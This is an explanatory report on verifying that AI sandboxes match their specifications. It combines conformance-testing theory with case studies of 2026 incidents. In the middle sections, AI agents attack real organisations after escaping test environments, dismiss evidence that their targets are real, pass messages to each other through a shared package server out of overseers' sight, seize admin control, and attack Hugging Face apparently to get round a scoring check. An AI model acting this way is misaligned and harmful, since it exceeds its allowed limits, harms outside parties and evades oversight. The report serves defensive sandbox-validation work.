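# Checking Whether a Sandboxed AI's World Matches Its Specification

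## What it means for a sandbox to match its specification

A sandbox is an environment meant to confine an AI system's actions and observations to a declared set. Developers use sandboxes to train and evaluate AI agents, which are systems that act over many steps by running programs, calling tools and reading the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a sandboxed environment as a faithful replica in which the agent can fail and recover without irreversible harm. Some sandboxes are simulated worlds, such as a robot arm in a physics simulator, a taxi on a grid or a population through which a disease spreads. Others are ordinary computing environments with barriers around them. These are often built from containers, which give each program its own files and processes but share one operating-system kernel. According to *AgentBay* (2025), a sandbox for agents has to isolate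 processes, the file system and the network.

The specification is the written statement of what the sandbox should contain, permit and do. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), an environment consists of the description given to the agent, the dynamics that accept or reject its actions and return observations, and the conditions under which a run ends. Changing any of these changes the specification, even if the task stays the same. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, use a broader definition that includes the resources an agent can inspect, the tools it can call, the state it can change and the feedback it receives. The developer's model is what the developer believes about the sandbox, including unwritten assumptions. The actual system is the hardware, software, connections and stored data that are really there.

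Any two of these can disagree. The specification and the actual system disagreed in Taxi, a small grid world in Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's library of simulated worlds for training AI systems. Taxi gained an option for rainy weather in June 2025. According to the *Gymnasium Release Notes*, the maintainers corrected the option in April 2026 because it had not behaved as documented.

A developer can also misunderstand a specification that the system meets exactly. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, lets developers restrict traffic with rules called network policies. One standard policy is called "deny all", and a developer may well assume that it blocks all traffic. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* documentation guarantees only that it blocks connections over three protocols, TCP, UDP and SCTP. For other protocols, such as ICMP, which the "ping"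 command uses, the result depends on the network software in use. Traffic between a pod (a group of containers) and the machine it runs on always gets through.

A specification leaves many points out, and the developer's understanding of the actual system can be wrong on those points without contradicting any document. A user of LXC, another container system, reported on GitHub that a standard call for the system load returned a figure derived from the load of the whole host computer, even when the call was made inside a container. The user was monitoring the containers and had expected the figure to describe their load.

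### States, traces and conformance

To define matching precisely, testers describe a system by its states, inputs and outputs. A state is everything the system has stored that can affect what it does next. An input is something done to the system, an output is something it gives back, and a trace is a record of inputs and outputs in order. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2025) uses the example of a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked. Pushing the bar of the locked turnstile gives the output "locked". Inserting a coin gives no output but unlocks the turnstile, so the next push gives the output "free". The trace is "push, locked; coin, nothing; push, free". The two pushes give different outputs because of the coin, which had no visible effect when it was inserted.

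Formally, such a system is a Mealy machine, which has a set of states, a starting state and two functions. For a state q and an input i, δ(q, i) is the next state and λ(q, i) is the output. Two machines are equivalent if every sequence of inputs, applied from the starting state, gives the same sequence of outputs in both, even if their internal states and transitions differ.

Equivalence is too strict for most sandboxes. Simulated worlds contain chance and networks contain delays, so a specification has to allow several outcomes. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) gives the natural weaker relation, in which every trace of the implementation must also be a trace of the specification. Only what an observer can see counts, so *Automatically Checking Conformance on Asynchronous Reactive Systems* (2019) deletes a system's internal actions before comparing. A system therefore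 conforms when its specification allows every observable trace the system can produce.

Taken literally, this definition has a hole. A system that does nothing produces no forbidden trace and so conforms to every specification. The usual repair is a relation called ioco, for input-output conformance, which treats silence as one more output that the specification must permit. As *A conformance relation and complete test suites for I/O systems* (2019) sets it out, for every observable trace σ of the specification,

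out(actual system after σ) ⊆ out(specification after σ),

where "out" is the set of outputs possible at that point. The actual system may therefore give fewer outputs than the specification allows and, as *Tester versus Bug* (2018) points out, may accept more inputs.

Because σ ranges only over traces of the specification, an implementation may respond in any way to those additional inputs, which the specification never mentions, and according to *Towards an I/O Conformance Testing Theory for Software Product Lines* (2015) conformance tests never try them. This is reasonable for a ticket machine, where an undocumented button does little harm. But a sandbox exists to confine, so an undocumented input that works is already a failure of confinement. The literal definition, with silence counted as an output, suits a sandbox better because it treats anything the specification does not allow as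 a divergence.

### Two senses of completeness

A developer who calls a description complete may mean that it represents every component that matters, or that it predicts every behaviour. These claims are easy to confuse, but a description can include every component that matters without predicting everything the system does.

One obstacle is the number of possible states. Vaandrager and Melse observe that each Boolean variable (a stored yes-or-no value) added to an implementation can double the number of extra states. Thirty such variables allow more than a billion combinations. Testers therefore work with a fault domain, a set of possible systems that they assume contains the real one.

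The other obstacle is that known parts can have consequences nobody has worked out. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) examines agent-based models, the simulated populations that epidemiologists use to compare policies. The modellers write these worlds themselves and fully specify the simulated process. In the simplest example, two people may each catch an infection, and in the intended model neither infection can affect the other. The program draws a random number to decide whether person 1 is infected. If so, it draws another to set the incubation time. Either way, it then draws a number for person 2. All the draws come from one generator, which produces a fixed sequence R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on for a given starting value, the seed.

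Suppose that person 1 falls ill in the run without vaccination. R₁ decided the infection, R₂ set the incubation time, and R₃ decides the fate of person 2. In the second run a vaccine protects person 1, the incubation draw never takes place, and R₂ decides the fate of person 2. If I₁ is 1 when person 1 is infected and 0 otherwise, the position of the number used for person 2 is

K₂ = 2 + I₁.

Vaccinating one person in only one of the two runs can thus change whether an unconnected person falls ill. Even a placebo can do this, because if the program makes one extra draw to check whether a useless vaccine worked, every later event receives a different random number.

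Nothing in this world is concealed. The random number generator is in the code, and a single central generator is typical of agent-based modelling in epidemiology, according to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024). Even if the modellers' description omitted the generator's position, they had written the program that contained it but had not recognised its consequence.

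Buffalo and colleagues limit the fault to comparisons between scenarios. Within a single scenario the model still gives a well-defined distribution of outcomes, and the unintended path shows only when someone runs two scenarios from the same seed and compares them event by event. They fix this by computing each random number from the seed and an identifier for the event, so that the order of the draws no longer matters. The modeller then has to decide which events in two different histories count as the same event. If a patient meets a different nurse at the same appointment, the random number could stay the same because the appointment is the same, or change because the nurse is different. Both answers are coherent, and the choice cannot be automated. So the modeller had left this choice open in the specification too, and using the ordinary generator had fixed it by accident.

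### Four kinds of divergence

A divergence is any difference between the specification and the structure, behaviour or state of the actual system. It can be an extra component, an undeclared channel, a missing or broken component, or incorrect stored state.

An extra component is something present in the sandbox but not in its specification. The 1980 Atari game *Adventure* contained a message that its programmer, Warren Robinett, had hidden without telling the company. In the container environments used to evaluate coding agents, the equivalent is often a leftover file. Shao and colleagues describe a reference solution left beside the code that the agent has to repair. Reading that solution changes what the test measures. They also point out that an exposed file does not invalidate a run in which the agent never used it.

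An undeclared channel is a path between parts of the sandbox that the specification omits, even if it lists every part. The shared random-number generator is such a channel in a simulated world. Containers that appear isolated can have one in the kernel they share, because some kernel state, such as the table of open files, remains common to them. *OSmosis* (2023) describes how one application can deny service to another through this shared state. In *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of products for running code in isolation, sandboxes that shared the host's kernel also exposed details of the host machine to the programs inside. The study attributes this to the architecture, so patching a single file would not fix it.

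The observation for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, consisted of 111 numbers, 84 of which gave the contact forces on its body. In a bug report on GitHub, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, a user pointed out that all 84 were always zero, although the robot was standing on the ground. Other users tied the fault to version 2.0 of the physics simulator. The Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the official description of this world, still warns about it. It also notes that six of the 84 numbers belonged to the fixed background of the world, where the force is zero by design, so whether a zero was a fault depended on which number it was.

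A container environment may lack the component that enforces its rules. Kubernetes accepts and stores a network policy, but the policy has no effect without a separate plugin that can enforce it. The standard installation of minikube, a tool that runs Kubernetes on a developer's own computer, lacks this support, according to minikube's *Network Policy*. A developer who checks the stored policy there will see nothing wrong, even though traffic the policy should block still gets through.

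Finally, all the parts can be present, working and properly connected while the data in them are wrong. The version history in the Farama Foundation's *Reach*, which describes a simulated robot arm, records two such faults. Before version 3, a reset did not properly restore the arm's internal state, and before version 4, the starting state differed from the one in the documentation. Kubernetes can briefly have the same kind of fault. If a pod starts before the plugin has processed a new policy, it may run unprotected because the plugin's stored rules are out of date, even though the policy and the plugin are both in order. The API offers no way to tell when the plugin has finished processing the policy.

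### Two agents and a package server

These kinds can occur together. In an invented example, a developer runs two AI agents, A and B, in separate containers with no outbound network. Both can reach a shared package server, where they fetch the software libraries they need. The specification lists these parts and states that neither agent can affect what the other sees. However, the server keeps a log of the requests it receives, and both agents can read this log, which the developer has not modelled.

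In the developer's model, the server has a single unchanging state, its stock of packages, and always gives the same answer to the same request. The actual server also keeps a record that grows with each request. When A requests a package, A receives it and notices nothing else, but B can see the change by reading the record. The record is a hidden component, meaning a part of the actual system that affects what happens but is absent from the developer's model. It also creates an undeclared channel from A's request to B's observation. A developer who checks only the parts listed in the specification will find them all present and working, and will miss the record.

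Whether this system conforms depends on how one treats an input that the specification omits. If the specification does not mention reading the record, ioco allows any response from the server, so the system can pass. Under the stricter definition, the first trace in which B reads the record is a divergence. Checking the clause about mutual influence requires more than either definition, because a single trace of B's observations may not settle it. The developer has to keep B's actions the same, vary A's, and compare what B sees, much as finding the fault in the epidemic model requires comparing two runs.

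Suppose B begins to fetch the same obscure packages as A, in the same order, although the two have different tasks. B may have arrived at the list independently, perhaps because both agents run on the same AI model, or it may have read the list in the record. A log of only the package requests would look the same in both cases. Similar difficulties arise in practice. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), Anthropic has reported that models told their environment was offline treated real systems as part of the exercise. The user who found the 84 zeros in Ant asked the maintainers whether this was the expected behaviour. A developer whose AI does something unexpected has to ask a harder question, which is whether the AI acted in an unforeseen way inside the specified world or the world didn't match its specification.

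## Cases in which a sandbox differed from what its builders believed

In 2026, AI systems under test at Anthropic and OpenAI broke into the computers of real organisations from sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet. Anthropic's test environments had an open connection that nobody at the company knew about. At OpenAI, the systems got out through a package server that the company had installed on purpose. Both companies published accounts detailed enough to compare what they had specified with what was there. Three older cases come from experiments with evolutionary search, in which hardware and simulators had properties that their users had not modelled.

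### An internet connection that the prompt ruled out

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, it tests how well the model can attack computer systems. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Irregular, an outside security-testing company, built some of the environments.

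Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompt, which contained the specification, told the model that its environment was a simulation and that it had no internet access. The machines actually had a live internet connection, which was an undeclared channel. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew of the connection until late July. The specification accurately stated what Anthropic believed about the system, but that belief was wrong.

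Anthropic found the connection by searching its records, not by inspecting the sandboxes. It began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, six had reached the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated to April. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Irregular was still investigating when the news broke, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

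### How the models interpreted the evidence

Each of the three models involved came across signs that its targets were real. Such signs are ambiguous in a capture-the-flag exercise because, as Anthropic points out, builders of these exercises commonly include realistic details.

Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, a company whose name happened to match the domain name of a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. The model did not stop in any of the four runs, although in each it eventually wrote that the system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

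Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing it on the real internet would be an attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet was simulated. Its reasons included not recognising the authorities that had issued the security certificates for its connections, although they were genuine. It also took the year shown on the machines, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. When automatic security scanners installed the package, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

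The third model, an internal research model, could not reach its fictional target either. It scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Late in the run it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

In July Anthropic described all this as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, saying they had acted on a false belief that Anthropic's own prompt had given them. On 9 September it withdrew its firmer claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them only on what the models wrote. It had since shown the outputs from the Mythos 5 run, one at a time and without context, to separate instances of the same model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real only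 three times, in about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also restarted the Mythos 5 run from intermediate points with altered evidence. Stronger signs of a real internet made the model more likely to write that the internet might be real, but did not significantly change what it did. It gave up its original route to publishing the package only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of the continuations. In similar tests, the research model carried on with the attack in most continuations, which makes its original decision to stop look less reassuring.

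These experiments are more about the models than the sandbox, but they are relevant to how a developer can discover a divergence. A model's written opinion of its environment is weak evidence of what that environment is like, even when the model has seen enough to reach the right answer.

### The incident that the first review missed

Anthropic's September post also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This raised the count to seven runs and the longest delay before discovery to about seven months. In the first review, an AI agent had searched the transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. The review missed a set of transcripts from other environments that also had access, which Anthropic came across in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI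 systems. A mistaken belief about which environments had internet access had caused the incidents, and a similar one seems to have limited the first review.

The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This result still depends on which signs the scan looked for and on Claude's judgement in the review.

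In the January run, the model caused a second mismatch between the sandbox and its specification. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, it gave its target a network address that was already in use, which broke the target and made the task impossible. The specification still described a reachable target, but the sandbox no longer had one. The model tried eight times to leave the exercise, long before any person knew the target was broken, but it had no working way to end the run. It then found a real machine belonging to a third party, treated it as part of the exercise and attacked it.

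METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. A METR report on Anthropic published on 5 November is separate from that investigation. It covers the company's use of AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

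### The checks that Anthropic says it lacked

Anthropic said in July that carefully validating every path to the internet before the evaluations began, or monitoring the evaluation logs in real time, would have exposed the open connection sooner. It added that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. These are ordinary checks, and any of them could have worked at any point from January onwards, because the runs were long (about 10 to 34 hours of active work each) and the models' traffic to outside systems was not hidden.

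A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified a more general problem, that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. When Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. During a month-long freeze that began in April, it had also flagged over 10% of the training environments then in use for problems that included broken tasks and misconfiguration.

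Under its new rules, evaluators should check before every evaluation that the sandbox is isolated and confirm that each task is solvable in principle. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If a connection is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches is simulated.

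### A package server that became a message board

The invented example of two agents and a package server resembles a real, much larger case. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a research environment that gave each run its own isolated container. The agents fetched packages from an internal server running Artifactory instead of from public registries. The specification included both the server and the agents' access to it.

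The developers had not accounted for agents also leaving things on the server for other agents to find. Many runs used the same credentials. On 12 May 2026, during training, an agent that needed a file it could not reach wrote a note on the server asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. This required only the credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, not a security flaw. This was another undeclared channel, but it ran through a component that everybody knew about.

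Later that month agents also found a way to the internet through the same server. OpenAI gives the following signals and responses.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI names no countermeasure |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
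| 5 July | An alert after heavy agent traffic had made the server unavailable; responders found that agents had gained administrator control | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted requests; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity associated with the server's identity permissions | Investigated, stopped the evaluation, and on 20 July connected the activity with a break-in at Hugging Face |

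The staff who responded in June knew that agents were using the server to exchange messages. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents on 5 and 6 July did not know of the message board or see why it mattered. Their measures dealt with the intrusion. On 8 July agents found another way to leave messages, which also required only the permissions for installing packages. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

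Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents four days later, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. This was almost ten weeks after the first request on the server, and about eight weeks after an OpenAI team had first seen the message board in use. OpenAI then disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and later removed the server from the research environment.

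The independent evidence covers only part of this period. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The developers had meant to isolate all the agents from one another. According to METR, the package server was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate, and agents could see what others were installing even before any of them tried to communicate.

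METR's figures are probably close to complete for the main message board, but some agents also communicated elsewhere, and agents had altered outputs in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators did not examine the events of May or OpenAI's response, so the dates and decisions in the table come mainly from OpenAI's own account.

### Tasks that had no solution

ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the July incident, also differed from its specification. It measures whether a model can turn a known weakness in a piece of software into a working attack, and its specification implies that every task has a solution. But it is not always easy to tell whether a weakness permits an attack, and its builders unintentionally included some weaknesses that do not, which this report classes as a missing component.

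OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, though this does not prove that all 198 are impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR likewise found that the agents that began to search the package server for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. The first notes in May also came about when agents in training received tasks that depended on files they could not reach.

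The same pattern appears in most of the Anthropic incidents. Opus 4.7 and the research model had failed to reach their fictional targets before they turned to real ones, and the early Opus 4.6 had broken its fictional target. The Mythos 5 case is less clear, because Anthropic considers it plausible that the route the model followed was an intended solution. A broken task gives an agent a reason to try everything within reach, which makes it more likely to find an undeclared channel that already exists.

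The agents were also wrong about the sandbox. According to METR, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but thought the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never added such a check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. If METR is right, the attack was mainly an attempt to get round a check that did not exist.

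### The same behaviour in a sandbox that matched

Harmful behaviour of this kind can occur even in a sandbox that matches its specification. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tests in which it deliberately allowed internet access. According to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. AISI found that no model had escaped its sandbox.

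The most serious of these episodes again involved Mythos 5. After failing to solve its task, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* summarises the reviews that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. AISI found that the model continued the attack even when told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The sandbox's fault therefore does not fully explain what the model did, although a sealed connection would have protected outsiders in the earlier incidents.

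Meta has also disclosed an incident, which involved its Muse Spark model. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular operated the environment in that case, as it did in Anthropic's and in a separate incident involving OpenAI. When several developers rely on one contractor, a mistaken assumption about its environments can affect all of them.

### Evolved circuits and a faulty simulator

A search process can use a property of the apparatus that the experimenter didn't model, without reasoning or intent. In evolutionary search, a program generates many candidate designs, scores each one, and builds the next generation from varied copies of the best. Whatever raises the score tends to survive, whether or not the experimenter's description includes it.

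In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a chip whose logic cells and connections software can rearrange. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, and Thompson's program tested each candidate on the real chip. In the digital description of such a chip, one cell can influence another only through the connections between them. Once he had a working circuit, Thompson held individual cells at constant values to find out which ones affected its performance. Some cells affected it even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. He suggested that they acted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

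This was also an undeclared channel, and the experimenter found it himself when he analysed the finished circuit. He was less surprised than a developer relying on the digital description would be, because he had left out the clock signal that normally keeps such a chip's behaviour digital. He wanted evolution to be free to use the physics of the silicon.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002) describes how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve oscillators, circuits that generate their own regular signal, from transistors on a circuit board. Some of the successful circuits turned out to be receivers. They used the tracks on the board as an aerial to pick up radio signals from nearby computers, then amplified them. The experimenters had specified the parts on the board, but the system also included the electrical equipment around it.

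A simulator can also have such properties, even though people wrote all of it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) collects dozens of researchers' accounts of unexpected results. In one, Robert Feldt was using evolutionary search to design a braking system for aircraft landing on a carrier, and the simulator penalised designs that put too much force on the aircraft. Very good solutions appeared suspiciously fast. Feldt found that some produced a force too large for the program to store, which the program recorded as zero. The component that calculated the force worked for ordinary values but failed for values that nobody had expected a design to produce.

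### Three ways for a description to fall short

In each of these cases, a system tried a great many actions or designs until it reached behaviour the builders had not described. People usually noticed a consequence before they noticed the divergence. OpenAI's responders saw an overloaded server and strange network traffic, Feldt saw results that were too good, and Anthropic checked its own records only because another company had reported an escape.

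A developer would have needed a different check in each case. Anthropic's specification contained a false statement about the internet connection. A developer could have refuted it within minutes by trying to reach an outside address from the test machines, although a failed attempt would not have ruled out other paths. OpenAI's package server would have passed an inventory, because it was an approved component and delivered packages as intended. Somebody had to ask what else an agent could do with the server, and whether another agent could see the result, to find the channel. Thompson's chip was harder still to check, because a digital description has no terms for the power supply or for coupling between neighbouring cells, so reading it more carefully could not have revealed that path. Thompson found it only by changing individual cells on the real chip and measuring the output.

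## What black-box tests can prove about hidden states

In black-box testing, a developer who cannot look inside a sandbox sends it inputs and compares its outputs with the specification. In the standard theory, the specification and the actual system are both finite state machines, like the turnstile described earlier. The developer knows every state of the specified machine but observes only the inputs and outputs of the actual one. A test is a finite sequence of inputs applied from the starting state, and a test suite is a finite set of tests. The actual system passes if it gives the specified output at every step. Extra states represent a hidden component, such as the log on the invented package server.

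### Why no finite test suite is complete

A test suite is complete if only systems equivalent to the specification can pass it. Vaandrager and Melse give a short proof that no finite suite is complete. Let N be the number of inputs in the longest test. A machine that behaves as specified for the first N inputs and differently afterwards passes every test, even though it is not equivalent to the specification.

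Suppose the longest test of a turnstile has 1,000 inputs. A faulty turnstile could count the inputs since its last reset and open for everybody from the 1,001st onwards. The counter needs only ten yes-or-no variables, which have 1,024 combinations. A test of 1,001 pushes would expose this turnstile, but a suite that ends there would miss one that counts to 1,001. Every faulty machine fails some test. However, *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) states that for any finite suite, somebody can construct a non-equivalent machine that gives the same outputs on all of it.

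Even a small hidden part can take a great many tests to find. In 1956 Edward Moore described machines that work like combination locks. Such a machine gives the same output until somebody enters the right code, and a wrong input can send it back to the start. If there are p possible inputs and the code has length L, the tester may have to try all pᴸ codes. Yannakakis's *Testing, Optimization, and Games* gives this number as pⁿ⁻¹ for a lock with n states, because its code has n − 1 inputs. With ten possible inputs and a six-digit code, the lock has only seven states but a million possible codes. Knowing exactly how the lock works does not help, because each failed attempt rules out only one code.

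A tester who knows the length of the code can finish the search, but a tester can't finish searching the counting turnstile's behavior because nothing limits how far it might count. A finite test suite can therefore provide a guarantee only if the developer assumes some limit on what is hidden.

### How a fault domain restores the guarantee

Testers express this assumption as a fault domain, which is a set of machines. A suite is complete for a fault domain if every machine in the domain that passes the suite is equivalent to the specification. The most widely studied domain contains all machines with at most m states. If the specification has n states, the developer allows for e = m − n extra states. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2022) describes e as a measure of the uncertainty about the black box.

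A system that passes a complete suite is either equivalent to the specification or outside the fault domain. The tests cannot rule out the second possibility, so the developer needs some other reason to believe that the system is inside the fault domain.

### The W-method

M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 independently published a way to build a complete suite for this domain, now known as the W-method. The specification must define an output for every input in every state, and no two of its states may behave identically. Gargantini, in *Conformance Testing*, adds that the actual system must accept the same inputs as the specification and must not change during testing. Each test starts with a reset and then has up to four parts:

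1. The tester brings the system to one of the specified states, using a sequence chosen in advance. For the turnstile, the empty sequence reaches "locked" and "coin" reaches "unlocked".
2. The tester tries one of the possible inputs in that state.
3. The tester adds up to e arbitrary inputs. Across the whole suite these cover every combination, so that the tests reach any extra states.
4. The tester finishes with a sequence that helps to tell the states apart. The set of these sequences, called W, must contain a sequence for every pair of specified states to which the two respond differently. For the turnstile, "push" alone is enough.

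A system can give the right output and still move to the wrong state. Gargantini illustrates this with a specification that has three states and two inputs, a and b. In one faulty version, every transition leads to the wrong state. The sequence ababab, which uses each specified transition once, still produces exactly the specified outputs. The sequence bababa also uses each transition once, but it exposes the faults. Trying every input in every specified state is therefore not enough to show that the system moves to the correct states.

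For a sandbox with five specified states and ten inputs, the first two parts give at most 1 + 5·10 = 51 sequences, counting the empty one. The third part multiplies this by 1 + 10 + … + 10ᵉ. The fourth needs at most n − 1 = 4 sequences, so the suite has at most

(1 + 5·10) · (1 + 10 + … + 10ᵉ) · 4

tests. The times below assume that one test, with its reset, takes one second.

| Extra states allowed (e) | Maximum number of tests | Time |
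|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | under 4 minutes |
| 1 | 2,244 | 37 minutes |
| 2 | 22,644 | about 6 hours |
| 5 | 22,666,644 | 262 days |

The actual number of tests is often lower, because many tests are the beginnings of longer ones and the set W may be smaller. The main difficulty is how fast the limit grows as states are added. One hidden yes-or-no variable can double five states to ten, the last row of the table. Two such variables can make twenty states, which raises the limit above 200 quadrillion tests.

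Later methods often need fewer tests in experiments, mostly because they choose the final sequences better. According to Larrauri and Bloem, none of them improves on the W-method in the worst case, and the arbitrary inputs in the middle are unavoidable. This is because the actual system may contain a combination lock, which Gargantini describes as K extra states in a row behind one of the specified states, with a fault only in the last of them. To be sure of finding the fault, the tester must try all pᴷ⁺¹ input sequences from every specified state, because the lock could be behind any of them. With ten inputs (p = 10) and five extra states (K = 5), that is a million sequences from each specified state.

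### Limiting the distance to hidden states

F. C. Hennie pointed out the exponential growth in 1964 and wrote that further work was needed before testers could handle systems "in which the number of states may increase appreciably". The W-method did not solve this problem, because the amount of testing it requires is moderate only while e stays small. Vaandrager and Melse object that a tester of a black box usually has no sensible way to justify a small e.

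They make a different assumption, that every hidden state lies close to a known one. Let A be the set of sequences with which the tester reaches the specified states. Their fault domain contains every machine in which each state is reachable by a sequence from A followed by at most k further inputs. If A contains n sequences, including the beginnings of all its members, such a machine can have up to

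n + (1 + p + … + pᵏ⁻¹)(np − n + 1)

states. For the sandbox with five states and ten inputs, this gives 51 states for k = 1 and 511 for k = 2. Vaandrager and Melse use the example of the server that handles TCP connections in the FreeBSD operating system. An earlier study had learned a model of it with 55 states and 13 inputs, and for k = 2 the fault domain includes machines with up to 9,309 states.

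They add a second group of machines, those in which two different sequences from A lead to equivalent states, whatever the total number of states. A suite that is complete for both groups is k-A-complete. If A is finite and contains the empty sequence, the two groups together include every machine with at most |A| + k states, where |A| is the number of sequences in A. The new guarantee therefore covers everything the old one did.

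### The conditions of the theorem

The main theorem of Vaandrager and Melse gives conditions under which a suite is k-A-complete. It treats the suite as a tree in which tests with the same beginning share a branch, and each node is the point reached after some sequence of inputs. Two nodes are apart if the tests include the same continuation from both and the specification gives different outputs for it. The tree must contain a basis, which is a set of nodes with three properties: it has exactly one node for each specified state, all its nodes are apart from one another, and every node on the path to a basis node is also in the basis. A then consists of the sequences that lead to the basis nodes. Nodes one input beyond the basis form level 0, the nodes after them form level 1, and so on. The suite is k-A-complete if

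- the tests try every input from each basis node and from each node on a level below k;
- each node on level k is apart from all the basis nodes except one; and
- whenever a node on level k and a node on a lower level are not apart, both are apart from exactly the same basis nodes.

The first condition requires the tests to cover everything within k inputs of the basis and one step further. The second lets the tester match each end point to a specified state. The third addresses cases where a single hidden state resembles one specified state in some tests and a different one in others. Without this third condition, a faulty machine can satisfy the other two and escape detection.

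These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A program can check them in time proportional to the square of the number of nodes, so a developer can also apply them to an existing suite. Vaandrager and Melse consider the check practical for realistic protocols when k is 2 or 3, but not for larger systems whose trees have millions of nodes.

The W-method, Wp-method and HSI-method meet the conditions, as do UIOv, ADS and hybrid ADS, which are special cases of Wp or HSI. The Wp-method refines the W-method by applying, in its second phase, only the final sequences needed to recognise the expected state. The established methods H, SPY and SPYH are complete for the older domain but do not always produce k-A-complete suites.

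For a turnstile that may have one extra state, the SPYH-method gives five tests, with 20 inputs in total, that detect every faulty machine with up to three states. Vaandrager and Melse construct a faulty five-state turnstile that passes these tests, even though all its states are within one input of the states that A reaches. It goes wrong on the sequence coin, push, coin, push. The W-method for one extra state detects the fault because this sequence is one of its six tests, which have 22 inputs in total.

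### What the new guarantee adds

This result answers Hennie's problem because the same tests now give a much larger guarantee. With one extra state allowed, the W-method gives at most 2,244 tests for the example sandbox. The old proof covered systems with up to six states, and the new one also covers systems with up to 51 states if every state is at most one input away from a state that A reaches.

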